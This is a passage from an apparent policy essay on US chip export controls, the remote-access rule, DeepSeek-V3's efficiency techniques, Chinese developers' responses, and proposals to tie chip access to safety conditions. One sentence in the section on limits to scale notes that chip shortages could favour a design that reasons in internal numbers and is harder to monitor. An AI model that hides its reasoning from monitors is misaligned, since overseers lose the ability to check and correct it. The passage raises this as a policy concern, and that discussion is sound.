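The largest Olmo 3 model used 1,024 H100s for most of its pre-training, so an unlicensed Chinese customer with 760 chips could train a model of that size, but more slowly. A run of 10^26 FLOP, similar to the largest developers' runs, would take those 760 chips more than ten years under the earlier assumptions about speed and use. The rule therefore works much like a cap on training compute, and none of the AI laws described earlier has such a cap.

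The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the restrictions are meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Chinese companies may therefore use the same chips to train a shopping recommender but not a large language model, so data centre operators have to find out what their customers are running.

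Chip controls can be difficult to enforce when customers rent chips through other companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia on behalf of Alibaba. The rule covers indirect access, and BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

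### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also tried to control trained models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May, but on 13 May BIS told its officials not to enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

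Even if BIS had enforced this control, it would have restricted where a developer could send its weights, but not how the developer trained them. The control might have affected whether a developer published a model or kept it private, since it covered only private weights.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computing and memory

The best evidence that chip controls changed a model's design comes from DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments.

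The largest saving in computing comes from an architecture called mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 divides much of each layer into 256 small networks, called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Training a model of Llama's design on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, whereas DeepSeek-V3 stayed below it. A chip control that encourages efficient designs can therefore weaken laws that use compute to identify dangerous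 models.

The second technique saves memory, mainly when the model is running. To write the next token, a language model refers back to every earlier token, and it stores two sets of numbers for each to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these into one shorter set and reconstructs what it needs. It stores about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. For a 100,000-token document, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of about 52.

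DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory for each number and can in theory double the speed. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, so rounding errors can build up. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one very large number would not reduce the precision of all the others. It also kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

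### Which choices the chip limits explain

DeepSeek's engineers link only some of their decisions to restricted chips.

| Choice | Reason the engineers give | Link to export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Cheaper training | None stated |
| Compressed attention memory | Less memory when running the model | None stated |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Faster training and less memory | None stated |
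| Each token goes to experts on at most four servers | Connections between servers are slow | Presented as a response to the H800's limits |
| No splitting of individual calculations across chips in training | Connections within a server are too slow | Direct, because Nvidia had slowed them to comply |
| Just over 2,000 chips | "Policy and regulatory constraints" | Probably direct |

The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 in the formats used for AI, but Nvidia cut the speed of the connections between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Developers often split a single calculation across several chips, which must then constantly exchange results. Zhao and colleagues avoided splitting calculations this way in training because the slower connections made it inefficient. This changed the training method but not the model's architecture.

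The four-server limit did change the architecture, because it restricts which experts the router may choose. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers. Sending a token to all eight would have overloaded the connections between them, so the router picks experts on at most four. DeepSeek's engineers present the limit as a way to work with the H800, whose connections within a server are about four times as fast as those between servers.

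The export rules probably do not explain why DeepSeek limited traffic between servers. With unrestricted H100s, connections within a server would have been about nine times as fast as connections between servers. Traffic between servers would still have been the bottleneck, and DeepSeek would have had at least as much reason to limit it.

The number of chips DeepSeek installed is better evidence that the American controls had an effect. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but it installed only an eighth as many, which its engineers blame on "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the American controls, but these are the obvious candidate. With all 16,384 chips, DeepSeek could have trained a larger model or run more experiments.

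Cost alone could explain the three techniques that save the most. DeepSeek's technical report justifies them by efficiency and "economical costs", and compares its mixture of experts with GShard, a Google design that predates the 2022 controls. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists Mixtral as another mixture-of-experts model, and its French developer, Mistral AI, could buy unrestricted chips. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open model that had used it.

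Scarcity may still have made DeepSeek adopt these methods sooner or develop them further, since a company that can't buy more chips gains more from each saving than one that can. We can't know what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips, but the papers support the conclusion that the controls probably limited the scale of training and changed some of the engineering, while the main features of the architecture would have been attractive anyway.

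### Chinese developers since DeepSeek-V3

Chinese developers have since begun to use domestic chips, at least for running finished models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system. Training is harder to move to these chips because thousands of them have to exchange results for weeks, and the software has to work reliably on all of them.

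Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Moonshot would have less reason to expect this delay if Chinese chips were already a good substitute for training.

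Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. The new chip rule can't have caused the original delay, since it had been in force for only a week when the report appeared. Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Z.AI released a smaller model instead, with 750 billion parameters and a new design, and says it matches models three or four times as large. This looks like another case of efficiency replacing scale, though Z.AI must have begun work on the design before the rule took effect.

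One of the sources partly blamed the delay on American developers' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. Unlike chip controls, their safeguards directly restrict a choice of training data, and the companies can apply them without a foreign regulator's help.

Stanford HAI found that in March 2026, more than three years after the controls began, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. The controls had therefore not kept China far from the frontier, though the gap might have closed completely without them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

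### Limits on scale do not make training safer

A developer with too few chips has to compromise, but it decides where. It might choose a more efficient architecture, train a smaller model or wait longer for each run. It might also use less computing for safety tests. A shortage could also make the design described earlier more attractive, which reasons in internal numbers instead of words and is harder to monitor.

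To influence such choices, the supplier would have to make access to chips depend on them. The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales, but they concern other matters. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to judge applications individually if the exporter met certain conditions. The Federal Register (2026) lists them:

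- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States
- Sales to China must not delay American orders
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- The applicant must name remote users from China and seven other countries

These conditions limit who uses the chips and how many China gets. None requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities, filter its training data or keep records of a training run.

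The abandoned 2025 rule came slightly closer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as giving companies and countries access to large clusters of advanced chips if they accepted certain "safety and security mitigations". An earlier programme, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), lets the government approve a data centre in advance, so exporters don't need a separate licence for each shipment. A government could add a safety requirement to either kind of scheme.

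### Proposals to attach conditions to computing

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check such requirements. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run to check whether the record matched the saved weights. A supplier could refuse further chips to a developer whose records did not match.

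Cloud companies could apply conditions more easily than chip sellers could, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a run, whereas a seller can refuse only future deliveries and support once the buyer has the chip. The proposals Ansari cites would already have cloud companies check their customers' identities and keep records, so a safety condition would extend that role.

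The November 2026 rule may work against this. Chinese developers that lose access to rented American chips will have more reason to train in China, where neither the cloud company nor the US government can see their work. BIS could instead use its case-by-case reviews to license supply only if the customer follows certain safety practices. It has announced no such policy, and its stated aim is to keep advanced computing from Chinese companies, not to make their models safer.

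Conditions would also need a standard that an inspector can check. "Run these tests before using more than 10,000 chips" is fairly clear, while "use a safe training method" is not, because researchers don't agree on which methods are safe. Inspectors would face the same problems as the AI Office in judging whether a developer had tested its model honestly.

### Who could set the conditions

Only a few governments have enough control over the chip supply chain. The United States is home to Nvidia and to companies that make essential software and machinery. Taiwan has the leading factories, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips.

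The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some of the company's older models. These restrictions have affected how much computing is available to Chinese developers without regulating AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security added its own controls on chip-making equipment in December 2024, including new foreign direct product rules meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips.

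ASML gives Europe power over AI that doesn't depend on European consumers, but that power would be hard to use against a company like OpenAI. ASML sells to chip factories, not AI developers, so a condition on training would have to pass through the factory, the chip designer and the cloud company before it reached the developer. At each step, a company would have to enforce a Dutch rule against its own customer. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to make these companies enforce the rule, Europe would run short of chips too.

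The Netherlands also could not easily act alone. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including light sources made in California, so the United States could retaliate against the company. The AI Office has no say, because national governments issue export licences in the EU.

American export controls apply to chips that leave the country or go to foreign users, so they don't cover an American developer training a model in Texas. The US government could regulate that developer through ordinary domestic law, but no other government could use American chip controls to do it.

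### Whether controls speed up substitutes

Critics object that chip controls create the competitors that will make the controls useless. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which then has more money and users to help it improve its chips and software. Once those are good enough, the United States can no longer limit Chinese training or attach conditions to it.

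Defenders can reply that Huawei is limited more by production than by demand. China already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and the controls on machinery make advanced chips harder to produce regardless of demand. Moonshot's expected delays support this view for now, but they are weaker evidence about the next five or ten years, the period that matters to the critics.

The risk that buyers will switch to substitutes also depends on what the supplier wants. A complete ban gives them the strongest reason to switch, while a mild condition gives them little reason if the chips are much better than the alternatives. A government that wanted to influence safety practices would therefore do better to keep allowing sales and ask in return for something easy to provide, such as records of large training runs. But that would weaken the limit on scale, which is the main purpose of the current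 controls.

The buyer's government can refuse the bargain too. In 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell them. If the Chinese government objected to American inspectors checking training records, as it long objected to inspectors checking audit papers, it could tell its developers not to buy the chips.
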